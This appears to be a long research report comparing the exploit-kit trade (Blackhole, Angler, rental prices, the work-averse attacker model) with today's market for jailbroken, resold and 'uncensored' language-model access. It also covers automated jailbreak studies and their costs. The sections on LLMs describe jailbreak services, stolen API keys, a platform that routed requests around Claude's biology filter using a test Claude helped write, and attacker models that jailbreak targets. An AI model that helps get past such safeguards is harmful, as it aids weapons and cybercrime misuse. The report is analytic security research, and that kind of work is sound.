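Researchers usually cite MPack, from 2006, as the earliest kit. Trend Micro's *Exploit Kits*, a summary from about the end of 2014, credits Russian programmers with the first kits. A buyer typically paid once and installed the kit on a web server. When someone visited, the kit identified their browser and plug-ins, which were add-on programs such as Java and the animation and video player Flash. It then picked an exploit, code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, and used it to install the buyer's malware. If the visitor's software was up to date, the attack usually failed.

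In 2010, the developer of the Blackhole exploit kit began renting out servers with the kit already installed, and also registered the web addresses, updated the exploits and gave customers technical support. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says that kits became much more popular with this rental model, because a criminal could now hand nearly the whole attack to an expert.

The best measurement of Blackhole's reach is from spring 2012. In *Manufacturing Compromise*, Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012) studied 77,000 malicious web addresses, most of them flagged by Google, and collected more than 10,000 distinct programs that such addresses tried to install. They ran the programs in a sealed environment and sorted them into 32 malware families. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the malicious addresses. This figure understates its lead over other kits, because about half of the hacked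 websites led straight to a program file and the researchers could not tell whether a kit was involved. Among sites that led to a recognisable kit, about 57% led to Blackhole, and 78% led to either Blackhole or the runner-up, Incognito.

Russian police arrested Blackhole's author in 2013, and the kit soon disappeared. According to Trend Micro, the number of kits had grown steadily since 2006 and dipped in 2014, when 70 were still in circulation, attacking more than 100 flaws. Angler became the most prominent successor. In 2016 Russian police arrested about 50 people in an operation against Lurk, a gang that stole from banks, and in June Angler vanished too. Recorded Future, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes the suspects in *Exploit Kits, Though in Decline, Remain Powerful Tool for Delivering Malware* (2020) as people thought to be associated with Angler.

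### What the customer no longer had to know

An attack through a kit combined four kinds of work. Someone found a flaw and wrote an exploit for it. The kit's operator collected exploits, kept them working and hid them from antivirus software. Traffic sellers supplied the visitors, often by hacking legitimate websites to silently redirect people to the kit. The customer chose the malware and made money from the infected computers, for instance by stealing bank passwords or sending spam.

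Kit operators seldom did the first of these jobs themselves. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) reported an analysis of 18 exploits used by the top 20 kits. The crucial code in every exploit came from a security researcher's publication, a security firm's blog post or an earlier espionage attack. The most demanding part of the work therefore took the operators very little effort, and much of it came from people trying to improve security.

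Some services did more for customers than Blackhole's rental model by selling finished infections. The customer supplied a program and paid for each computer it reached. The service bought the traffic and might itself use Blackhole for the attack. These customers did not need to understand browsers, servers or hacked websites, but they still needed malware and a way to profit from it.

The prices that Grier and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate of what each infection cost. One traffic service paid website owners between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits, and screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggested that it infected 9% to 14% of visitors. Someone who bought 100,000 visits at those rates and rented Blackhole for a month at $500 would have spent $580 to $800 and infected 9,000 to 14,000 computers, at 4 to 9 cents each. Real customers probably paid more, since the traffic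 service would have added a margin, but even at several times the price, the whole attack would have cost only a few thousand dollars.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) reports prices from a Russian forum where criminals traded exploits between 2010 and 2017. Kits rented for a median of $400 and contained a median of seven exploits. Packages sold outside kits had a median price of $3,000 and usually contained one exploit, which the buyer still had to deliver to victims. Renting was cheaper because many customers shared the cost of each exploit.

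| Date | What the customer got | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Licence to run the Phoenix kit on one web domain | $400 | Grier and colleagues |
| 2012 | Licence for a newer version of Phoenix | From $2,200 | Grier and colleagues |
| 2012 | Rented Blackhole server | $50 for an hour to $500 for a month | Grier and colleagues |
| 2010–2017 | Rental of a kit on the Russian forum | $150 to $2,000 | Allodi |
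| Before December 2019 | A month's rental of one long-running kit | $700 | Recorded Future |
| December 2019 | A month's rental of the same kit's new version | $1,200 | Recorded Future |

The sources disagree about whether kits became cheaper. Allodi found that rents fell during the period while prices for more specialised products rose, but the sample had only six kits. Palo Alto Networks reported that the average price of kits had about doubled in two years. The list prices for the long-running kit also rose. But none of these prices would have kept out a criminal with modest savings.

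### Who could actually buy one

In 2012 Grier and colleagues assumed that anyone could buy an exploit kit, and were surprised by how few customers some kits seemed to have. Blackhole installed the widest range of malware, as expected of a product with many customers. Incognito was one of the most widespread kits in the world, but 92% of the domains that led to it delivered the same password-stealing program, which suggests that it served only a few criminals.

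Exploit kits later became harder to buy. The forum that Allodi studied began vetting applicants after Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, although it had relaxed the rules somewhat by 2017. Getting in took Allodi about six months and required a credible criminal identity on related forums and some knowledge of Russian. Recorded Future found that by 2020 operators usually limited themselves to 25 or 30 clients for security reasons and checked applicants' reputations and technical skills. Most of the kits still active were no longer advertised publicly.

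If all 70 kits in Trend Micro's count had taken 30 clients each, about 2,100 customers could have rented one at the same time. The actual number may have been much higher or lower, because the 30-client limit comes from a later period and some kits were sold outright. Still, the estimate suggests a market of thousands of criminals, each able to attack a very large number of people. Kits gave an expert's ability to many people who weren't experts, but mostly to people already involved in crime.

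The operators had good reason to keep their clients few and loyal. Twenty-five clients paying $700 each would bring in $17,500 a month, enough to buy two of the most expensive exploits on Allodi's forum. Some exploits never reached ordinary customers. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that Blackhole's author had begun buying custom exploits for a second kit that cost far more and was open to far fewer people.

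*Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) found little for sale to outsiders who wanted to commit cybercrime. It examined eight anonymous online markets that mainly sold drugs, including Silk Road and AlphaBay, from 2011 to 2017. The researchers listed the components a criminal business might want to buy, such as malware, hosting and ways to turn stolen data into cash. They then used a classifier to sort 44,000 listings and estimated sales from customer feedback.

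Criminals bought at least $8 million worth of goods and services for their businesses on these markets over the six years. More than 90% of that was in the "cash-out" category, which consisted largely of stolen payment card details. Exploits brought in $17,603. The median exploit listing cost about $5, and many were ordinary attacks on Microsoft Office. The researchers found no offers for three of the components on their list. They concluded that the commoditisation of cybercrime, meaning the sale of its parts as standard goods, was "a spottier phenomenon" than people had assumed.

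The FBI estimated that ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, earned over $1 billion in 2016. Van Wegberg and colleagues reason that if newcomers could have bought every part of a ransomware business from strangers, profits on that scale should have drawn many of them in, and sales of the parts should have soared. The researchers found that sales grew, but much less than this. They infer that some essential parts were still hard to buy.

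The researchers acknowledge that these markets were a poor place to look for exploit kits. Anonymous markets suit one-off purchases of standard goods, whereas a kit is a subscription that depends on regular updates and on trust between operator and client. The two studies measured different kinds of access, so these figures don't contradict Allodi's. Someone known on a Russian criminal forum could rent a working kit for a few hundred dollars, while a stranger on an anonymous market would mostly find stolen cards and cheap Office exploits. A loner with no criminal contacts may have found it harder to be accepted as a customer than to use the kit.

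### A few old flaws

Attackers used only around 100 of about 50,000 known flaws on a large scale, according to earlier work cited in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021). Most security advice, by contrast, assumes that someone will attack any serious flaw. The paper explains the low number by assuming that attackers avoid unnecessary work. Building a new exploit takes a lot of work, but continuing to use an old one takes almost none, so a mass attacker should keep using the old one until too few computers are vulnerable to it.

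In their model, the attacker waits for a time *T* before introducing a new exploit:

T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

Here *C* is the cost of building the new exploit, *r* is the revenue from each infected computer, and *M* is the number of computers that the new exploit would reach and the old one would not. The patching rate is λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait is longer when exploits are expensive and shorter when the new one reaches many more computers. A second exploit for the same version of a program reaches hardly any more, so *M* is close to zero. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version.

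Allodi and colleagues tested this on data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from more than a million computers, each tracked for up to three years. For pairs of attacks on the same computer, they checked whether the second attack used the same flaw as the first. Reuse was the most common pattern for every type of software. Even when the attacks came 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs involved the same exploit. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old one only after roughly 800 days. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the life of an exploit at two years.

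One apparent exception supports the theory. Attackers used two flaws in Internet Explorer 7 that became public 98 days apart, although under the model one should have been enough. When the researchers compared published exploits for the two flaws, they found that the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first with some names changed. It had taken almost no work to make, so even an attacker who wanted to avoid work had a reason to use it.

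The evidence has weaknesses. The researchers extracted their data in 2013, and the fullest version of the main statistical model explains only about 13% of the variation in how many computers were attacked. The results for server software were also mixed. Allodi and colleagues mention a rival explanation, that perhaps only a handful of people can write reliable exploits and they have no time to write more. The researchers doubt this because several competing sellers on the criminal markets still offered the same old exploits for long periods.

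Whichever explanation is right, mass cybercrime relied on a small supply of new expert work. On the forum that Allodi studied, about a third of the exploits with known dates had already been sold there, and the median wait for a new exploit for a given company's software was about six months. Yet 84% of the exploits on sale also appeared in Symantec's records of attacks on ordinary users. Because a few experts could supply the whole trade, making experts rarer would not have reduced attacks much unless it stopped nearly all the experts.

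Relying on so few exploits also made the attackers easier to defend against. Allodi and colleagues argue that a single filter rule against the one exploit in use can remove most of the risk to a given program, even if the program's other flaws remain. Repairing a hosted model leaves no unpatched copies to attack, so attackers may not be able to reuse the same jailbreaks for as long as they reused exploits.

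### Why the trade shrank

Exploit kits were most prominent between 2010 and 2017, according to Recorded Future. It counted ten new kits in 2017, five in 2018 and four in 2019. The decline has four plausible causes, which probably reinforced one another.

Arrests ended individual kits but not the trade. After Blackhole disappeared, other kits took over its business, and Palo Alto Networks observed that "there is always another one ready to take over the mantle." The Lurk arrests ended Angler, but activity around three other kits that Recorded Future tracked peaked in 2017 and 2018. Forum references to Angler and another leading kit fell, which Recorded Future links to the 2016 arrests, but by its own timeline the fall began in late 2017, more than a year later, so the link looks weak. The clearest effect of the arrests was to make sellers more cautious about whom they dealt with.

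What happened to Java is better evidence that safer browsers hurt the kits. In January 2013 an update tightened Java's default security settings, and around the same time the major browsers began blocking plug-ins. Java had been the most heavily targeted software in the early years of Allodi's forum, but new Java exploits there then plunged, while exploits for Microsoft and Adobe products kept appearing at a steady rate. The arrest of Blackhole's author that year cannot easily explain the difference, because it should have affected exploits for all three. The sample includes only 15 Java exploits, but the timing of their decline closely fits the technical changes.

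With Java gone, kit operators still had Flash. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) named it as the software that kits attacked most often and said that more than a billion connected systems had it installed. But browsers were restricting Flash for years before Adobe stopped supporting it, and no other plug-in was common enough to replace it. Adobe announced in 2017 that it would abandon Flash and ended support at the end of 2020, too late to explain the decline. By 2020 operators were running campaigns with old, already patched flaws in Flash and Internet Explorer, so they could reach only people who had not updated.

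Automatic updates steadily reduced the number of people running unpatched software. A kit that relied on published flaws needed a long delay between the release of a patch and its installation, and a browser that updates itself removes most of that delay. Faster patching also discourages investment in new exploits. In the work-averse model, a higher patching rate λ makes a new exploit lose its victims sooner, so the attacker waits longer before paying for one. Automatic updating is probably the most lasting of the technical causes, although none of these studies separates its effect from the others.

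Recorded Future gives most weight to a change in what customers wanted. Ransomware gangs had found that they could earn more by targeting large organisations than by infecting whoever visited a website. The simplest way into a large organisation was to buy access from someone who had already broken into its network. Safer browsers made this switch more attractive because a kit now delivered fewer victims for the same money.

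The decline was probably also smaller than it looked. Recorded Future relied heavily on public forum posts, and it found that sales had moved into private channels. Some ransomware gangs worked directly with kit operators, which would leave few traces on a forum.

### What took the kits' place

Criminals who sell access to networks divided the work further. An exploit kit's customer still had to provide malware and attract visitors, but someone who buys a working login to a company's network doesn't have to do either. Many such logins come from infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from infected computers. Criminals rent out infostealers too, and *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) lists 2022 prices starting at $75 a week, or $125 to $200 a month. A month's rental cost less than a month of Blackhole had ten years earlier, although the customer still had to get the infostealer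 onto victims' computers.

Developers adapted phishing kits, which imitate the login pages of banks and email services, to get past two-step login. Two-step login asks for a one-time code or a confirmation on the user's phone as well as a password, so a stolen password is not enough. Newer phishing kits sit between the victim and the real website and relay what each sends to the other. The victim completes both steps, and the kit's user takes over the logged-in session. As with the browser kits, an expert builds and maintains the system while customers rent it and send the phishing messages. Browser updates don't stop the attack, because it relies on deceiving a person rather than on a flaw in the browser. Security keys and passkeys do protect against it, since they respond only to the genuine site's address.

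Attacks on browsers also continued, mainly against phones and for espionage. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes DarkSword, a set of exploits for six flaws that together give an attacker full control of an iPhone when its owner visits a malicious website. Google found that several groups, including commercial surveillance companies and suspected state-backed hackers, had been using it since at least November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of the groups, a suspected Russian espionage group, had also used Coruna, an earlier iPhone exploit kit that had spread among groups in the same way.

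Some of these users did not seem to understand the tool well. A mistake in one group's version made it send some iPhones an exploit meant for a different version of Apple's software. In the suspected Russian group's version, Google found a comment in Russian suggesting that whoever deployed it didn't know whether a certain line was necessary. A Turkish surveillance company, by contrast, had added encryption and disguised the code. All of them seem to have started from the same basic material supplied by DarkSword's developers, who probably also wrote the data-stealing program that the suspected Russian group installed on victims' phones.

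None of these groups resembles the novice a hardened model is supposed to stop, and Google does not say what they paid. But like the browser kits, DarkSword gave several organisations an attack that some of them probably could not have built, and it made all of them dependent on one supplier and the same six flaws. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had fixed all six by the release of iOS 26.3. After that, no group could use DarkSword against an iPhone with the latest software. The suspected Russian group's campaign was still running in March 2026, when its remaining targets were Ukrainians who had not updated their phones.

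## How are jailbreaks packaged and sold?

People who sell help with misusing language models offer several products, which differ mainly in how much work the customer has to do. Customers who buy a collection of jailbreak prompts do the most, because they still have to find an account, paste in the text and decide what to do when the model refuses anyway. A stolen access key provides an account but no jailbreak, while a subscription to a jailbroken model provides both. A subscription to an uncensored model requires no jailbreak because the model has few or no safeguards.

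Much of what the public knows about these products comes from the sellers' adverts and from security companies that sell protection against them. Both groups benefit if the products look powerful. The firmest evidence is material the sellers didn't intend to publish, such as a website's code or an exposed customer count.

### From shared prompts to subscriptions

The simplest product is a prompt that anyone can copy and paste, and it seems to be losing its value. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) calls such jailbreaks "increasingly ineffective". Even so, Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes self-styled experienced users sharing templates and advice on criminal forums, and a forum user quoted in ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) said that cheap jailbreak prompts were on sale through Telegram. Since January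 2026, Sophos has also seen more criminals advertising for specialists to run AI for them, including prompt engineers. They would have less reason to hire anyone if a bought prompt were enough.

A subscription suits sellers better, because customers never see the jailbreak and the seller can replace it when it fails.

ThreatDown, the business arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, analyzed one subscription service in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (August 2026). The service had an ordinary website that Google indexed, a free plan and four paid plans costing $12.99 to $99 a month. Its sellers advertised it as an AI built for criminals and denied that it was a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's model.

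ThreatDown read the code that the site sent to visitors' browsers and found a list of suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators topped up their credit. The main model was xAI's Grok. The service rented other models for specialist work, listed Anthropic's Claude for long documents, and added a standard jailbreak to each request. The chatbot told ThreatDown it was Grok 4, whereas the code listed versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown treats the chatbot's answer as only suggestive, but the code is good evidence that the operators had no model of their own.

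The monthly plans cost 5 to 6.5 cents a message. The cheapest plan would cover three projects like the hypothetical 60-request one used earlier to illustrate the cost of safeguards, provided the answers were useful. ThreatDown established where the answers came from but did not report how useful they were to a criminal.

The service's homepage claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. These are advertising figures, but even if they are true, they amount to about eight messages per user, so most users were probably just trying the service out. At the pay-as-you-go price of 10 cents per message, all the messages together would have cost about $1,840.

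### Models sold as uncensored

Other sellers offer a model that supposedly never had safeguards or has lost them. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes one such service advertised underground and says the lack of restrictions lowers the technical barrier to cybercrime. SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models* covers another, which its operators assembled from several legitimate models and marketed on Telegram and a Russian hacking forum.

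These services sell convenience more than secrets, because a customer who pays for a model similar to those already published openly is paying someone else to run it. ThreatDown counted 6,644 openly published models with labels such as "uncensored", which people downloaded more than 22 million times in 30 days (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The label is also unreliable, since the service that ThreatDown examined made a similar promise while renting Grok. The difference matters for the skill barrier because a service that jailbreaks a commercial model gets past that model's safeguards, whereas one that runs an open-weight model avoids hardened models. Customers of an open-weight service also get a weaker assistant. Check Point Research found that self-hosted models still underperformed, and that commercial models remained the productive choice even for people with openly malicious aims.

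### Stolen keys and free credits

An API key is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use a model and identifies the account to bill. Someone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so someone who steals one can use a personal account without the password.

Kirk (2026), writing for the login security company Okta, describes the trade in *Inside the underground market for AI access*. One software architect received a bill for $25,000 of use he had not authorised, and another victim's bill was nearly $1 million. Resellers sometimes charge 70% to 90% less than the standard price. In August 2026 Okta examined one collection of stolen data released on Telegram. It covered 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and included thousands of working session tokens for technology and AI companies, as well as dozens of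 working API keys.

Some resellers of cheap access open large numbers of fake accounts, rather than stealing from customers, to collect the free credits that cloud companies give to new users. They then sell the use of those credits. One such service advertised several Claude models, and a configuration error by its operators revealed nearly 900 active users. That figure is more reliable than most in this market because the operators did not mean to publish it.

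A stolen key defeats account monitoring but leaves the model's refusals and filters in place. Symantec's researchers explain in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) that a thief stays anonymous and avoids the bans that a provider would impose for abuse. If a new key costs a few dollars, an attacker can replace a banned one for that price.

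Anthropic describes a supply chain in which thieves sell keys to brokers, and brokers supply resellers, who switch to another key when one runs out. One attacker used a single stolen key for about three weeks, and a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. These are rare published examples of how long packaged access lasts, but they don't show how long a jailbreak works.

Many of the resellers' customers want nothing forbidden. Some only want a discount, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that others are people in China getting around regional restrictions. But the same networks hide riskier users. Anthropic found one reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used it to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that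 includes smallpox. Claude's filters allowed the request because the research was dual-use and focused on weakening a virus. The account's history mixed many people's work, so Anthropic could not easily have used it to judge that customer.

Published prices are low throughout the market, but few come from confirmed sales. Two services in the table are described in more detail below. The price of the first comes from Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8*, and the price of the second comes from Maor's *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (2026). The 2023 price comes from Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026).

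| Product | Date | Price | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early chatbot for fraud | Mid-2023 | A few hundred dollars a month | Rapid7's account |
| Chatbot advertised as unrestricted | August 2026 | From $8 a month, after 50 free queries | Seller's advert, reported by Paubox |
| Resold key for Claude | March 2026 | $4 | A criminal's forum post, reported by Maor |
| Jailbroken access to commercial models | August 2026 | $12.99 to $99 a month | Seller's price list, reported by ThreatDown |
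| Resold access to commercial models | 2026 | Sometimes 70% to 90% below the standard price | Kirk's summary of sellers' offers |

### One seller's first three months

Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, followed the Russian-speaking seller mentioned earlier, whose hacking tool is a jailbreak run as a service. In March 2026 the seller opened an account on a Russian-language cybercrime forum and posted a free, detailed tutorial on jailbreaking Claude Opus. The seller explained that a newcomer had to earn trust by offering something useful, and told readers where to buy a Claude key for $4. Another member replied with technical comments confirming that the methods worked.

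On 21 June the seller returned with an automated service that looks for security weaknesses in websites. According to the advert, a customer enters a web address and gets a finished report in less than ten minutes. A jailbroken Claude model handles the most serious weaknesses, another company's model writes the report, and 14 conventional scanning tools do other parts of the work. The seller gave the first 50 testers free access and invited partners who could help make money from the service.

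The tutorial and the product offered much the same knowledge to different people. Readers of the tutorial needed a key, some patience and enough understanding to adapt the methods, but users of the product needed only a target.

Maor calls the result "a commercially deployed, actively marketed platform", which overstates the evidence. The account relies on the seller's own posts and includes no price, paying customer or independent test. The seller was offering free places and looking for partners, which looks more like a launch than an established business. It is also unclear how much the jailbreak contributed, since scanners of this kind were finding weaknesses in websites long before language models. The case does show that one person went quickly from explaining a jailbreak to offering it as a service.

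### A platform that chose the model for its users

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affected its ability to spread and evade the immune system. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application named a military research institute as the site. The filter blocked every related exchange, and Anthropic began an investigation.

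It traced the request to the platform for life scientists described at the start. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to hide where the users were. It also reached Claude through a service that kept no record of requests, so that nobody could review them later. The developer bought separate access from resellers to build the software.

The developer saw the scientists as customers and Claude's refusals as a product fault, so the platform sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. After getting around Anthropic's ban, the developer added an automatic test that ran before each release. The test submitted requests that Claude would normally refuse and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

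The platform stopped sending Claude the requests that its biology filter would block, so nobody had to jailbreak the filter, which worked as Anthropic intended. A scientist typed a question and got an answer from whichever model would give one, perhaps without knowing which model that was. Anthropic does not discuss the users' skill at jailbreaking, but they seem to have needed none.

Users of such a platform depend on the quality of the more permissive model, so it makes no difference to them whether an expert needs ten minutes or seven hours to jailbreak the best-protected one. Anthropic doesn't say how the permissive model's answers compared with Claude's. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, the filters confined a researcher to older, weaker Claude models, which the company judged gave only limited help. A platform that can switch between companies gives its users more choice of models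 than that researcher had.

### Creators, providers and users

A Microsoft lawsuit gives the most detailed public picture of how people divide this work. In late July 2024, the company noticed someone using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images with DALL-E, an OpenAI image generator that Microsoft offers through its cloud service. It sued ten unnamed people in December 2024 and asked in February 2025 to name four of them, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139.

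Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software for abusing generative AI. Providers adapted it and supplied it to users, often at different levels of service and price. Users made images with it, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes how each group in the network saved the next one work. The network had two main pieces of software. The user described an image in a simple program, and a relay sent the description to Microsoft's service with a stolen key and returned the result. Microsoft alleges that the program let "less sophisticated bad actors" use stolen keys without writing their own code. It also alleges that the software helped the group learn how to get around the content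 filters, and that the group made thousands of harmful images.

The three roles overlapped. Microsoft's diagram lists one defendant as a provider, but according to the complaint, that person also controlled the image program's code. Several defendants also ran their own versions of the relay, some of which connected to other companies' models as well. One piece of software could thus supply several competing providers, whereas an exploit kit usually depended on one operator.

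The complaint describes seven unnamed users, four of whom allegedly made abusive images. The other three gained access illegally but did not appear to make anything that broke Microsoft's rules, which again suggests that some customers in this trade just want free or cheap access. The total number of users is uncertain. An informant who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but the informant seemed to have a grudge, and Microsoft does not confirm the number.

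All of this comes from Microsoft's complaint, which contains allegations rather than a court's findings. Still, Microsoft had access to its own logs and had to put its claims before a judge, so its description deserves more weight than an advert. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* later called the network "AI-abuse-as-a-service".

The case is less useful for judging the most dangerous kinds of misuse. Making an abusive image takes one successful request and no further expertise, so a customer with the software has almost everything needed to do harm. Someone trying to build a weapon would still need much more.

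### What customers get for their money

Some sellers defraud their customers. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Even a seller who delivers the right model may put the customer at risk. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the operator of one discounted service could see everything its customers typed, so a customer planning a crime would be giving a stranger a written record of the plan. Herley and Florêncio's argument about stolen card numbers applies well here, because a newcomer can't easily tell honest sellers from cheats.

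Rapid7, a security company, describes the market as volatile and full of hype. It says some services are useful, others are public models repackaged at inflated prices, and many are short-lived or deceptive. Buyers can learn little from a famous name. The creator of one well-known criminal chatbot shut it down in August 2023, but unrelated sellers have kept using the name for products that share none of its code.

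Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* is much more alarming, describing a resilient underground trade at the end of 2025 and a barrier to entry that "has collapsed". Trend Micro and Rapid7 agree that criminals mostly rent or hijack other people's models instead of building their own, and differ mainly over how well the resulting products work. Rapid7's doubts are more persuasive because a company that sells protection has little to gain from calling the threat unreliable. Sophos, which also sells protection, did not validate the sellers' claims it collected and notes that many of them serve as marketing. It also found criminals who dismissed AI and told others to rely on their own skills.

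Researchers often cannot check sellers' boldest claims. The seller of the $8-a-month chatbot promised ransomware, phishing kits and other malware, but according to Ticong (2026), the security company Trellix could not independently verify the offer. The low price is therefore weak evidence that a novice can buy working ransomware for $8.

A product can be useful even if it is only a thin wrapper around a commercial model. Exploit-kit operators also relied on other people's discoveries, and their customers didn't mind as long as the kit infected computers. A wrapper around a strong model may well be more useful than anything a criminal could train. But the seller depends on suppliers that forbid the business. SiliconANGLE notes that Grok's rules ban both jailbreaking and reselling its output, so xAI could close the accounts behind the service as soon as it identified them.

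### Few signs of jailbreaks for the best-protected models

The products described so far mostly rely on less well-protected models. ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, reported on 16 June 2026 that it had looked for offers concerning Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 and found none on Telegram. It did find someone offering jailbreaks for two other Claude models, Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8. That person claimed to have others for nearly every major language model, but gave no prices.

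This is only slight evidence that hardening kept the sellers out. Anthropic released both models on 9 June, so they had been available for just a week. On 12 June the company announced that the US government had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, which left many sellers and customers even less time. ZeroFox's search for sales could also miss a jailbreak that someone gave away. A Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have got around Fable 5's built-in instructions within a day of its release and posted the method for free. ZeroFox does not confirm that the method worked, and one that gets around a model's instructions may not get past its separate filters.

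Later reports are consistent with ZeroFox's search. The website scanner launched in June used Opus 4.8, and the reseller with nearly 900 users advertised Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's September report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. In that case, another AI developer was trying to copy the model's abilities. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and anyone with a reliable jailbreak for Fable 5 would have good reason not to advertise it on Telegram.

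## Can AI models find jailbreaks without an expert?

Automated tools can find universal jailbreaks of weakly protected models for less than $100, without human guidance. Against the best-protected models, similar tools occasionally get forbidden answers, but the only automated attacks known to have done much better came from experts. Some tools use an attacker model, an AI model told to search for jailbreaks of another model, the target. Others combine known methods at random and keep whatever works.

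### Four attackers and nine targets

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, concluded that attacker models have made jailbreaking inexpensive and accessible to non-experts. Their study, published in Nature Communications, tested nine target models against four attackers, all reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The researchers gave each attacker written instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then left it to converse with the target for ten turns. Three language models, two of which were also targets, graded every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

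The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top grade at least once. The study tried each request with all 36 pairings of attacker and target, so the figure doesn't measure how often a single attempt works. Even for cybercrime, where the attackers did best, only 7.89% of the targets' replies got the top grade.

Results for individual targets are more informative because they show how much protection depended on the choice of target. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-grade answer to only 2 of the 70 requests (2.86%), even with all four attackers trying. DeepSeek-V3 gave one to 63 (90%), and GPT-4o, then probably the most widely used of the nine, to 43. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's models.

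The attackers also differed greatly. DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give a top-grade answer to 63 of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so for only 9, often because it revealed the purpose of the attack. When the researchers gave the same instructions to a model without the reasoning step, only 4 of 900 replies got the top grade.

A short instruction to jailbreak the target did not seem to work, so Hagendorff and colleagues wrote fuller instructions, which they refined through extensive testing and have not published. A person with no skill could give such instructions to an attacker model, but the study doesn't show that such a person could write them. It is better evidence that attacker models make it easy to package expertise for others to use than that they make expertise unnecessary.

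### Stronger attackers, stronger targets

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) predicts an attacker model's success from how its ability compares with the target's. It measures ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, and fits a line for each target. The median line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

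where logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. If attacker and target are equally capable, the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 70% against a target that scores 90% should succeed about 4% of the time, and with the scores reversed, about 82%.

If the pattern holds, the attacker models available to misusers will do worse against each new generation of targets unless they improve as fast as the targets do. The study forecasts that human red-teamers will also do worse once models become more capable than people. In the UK AI Security Institute's comparison, however, a model's ability explained less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

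Developers can also use their best models as attackers before release, while misusers are limited to models that are on sale or open to download. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to train one as a general-purpose red-teamer that would work even on unseen models, with the aim of testing and improving the robustness of frontier models.

### The price of a random search

FAR.AI tried a cruder method that needs no clever attacker. Its researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most adapted from public sources, and had software combine them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 from the same blocks. In July 2026 they ran all 1,500 against four leading models, using requests from five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and computer attacks. They counted an attack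 as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one field.

| Target | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

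FAR.AI's averages are its spending on each model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5 in computer crime alone, the average was $24 per jailbreak, according to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* also estimates what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably. It counts near-copies of an attack as a single discovery, because ten variants of the same idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas. The estimated costs are still small, even for someone acting alone: $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field.

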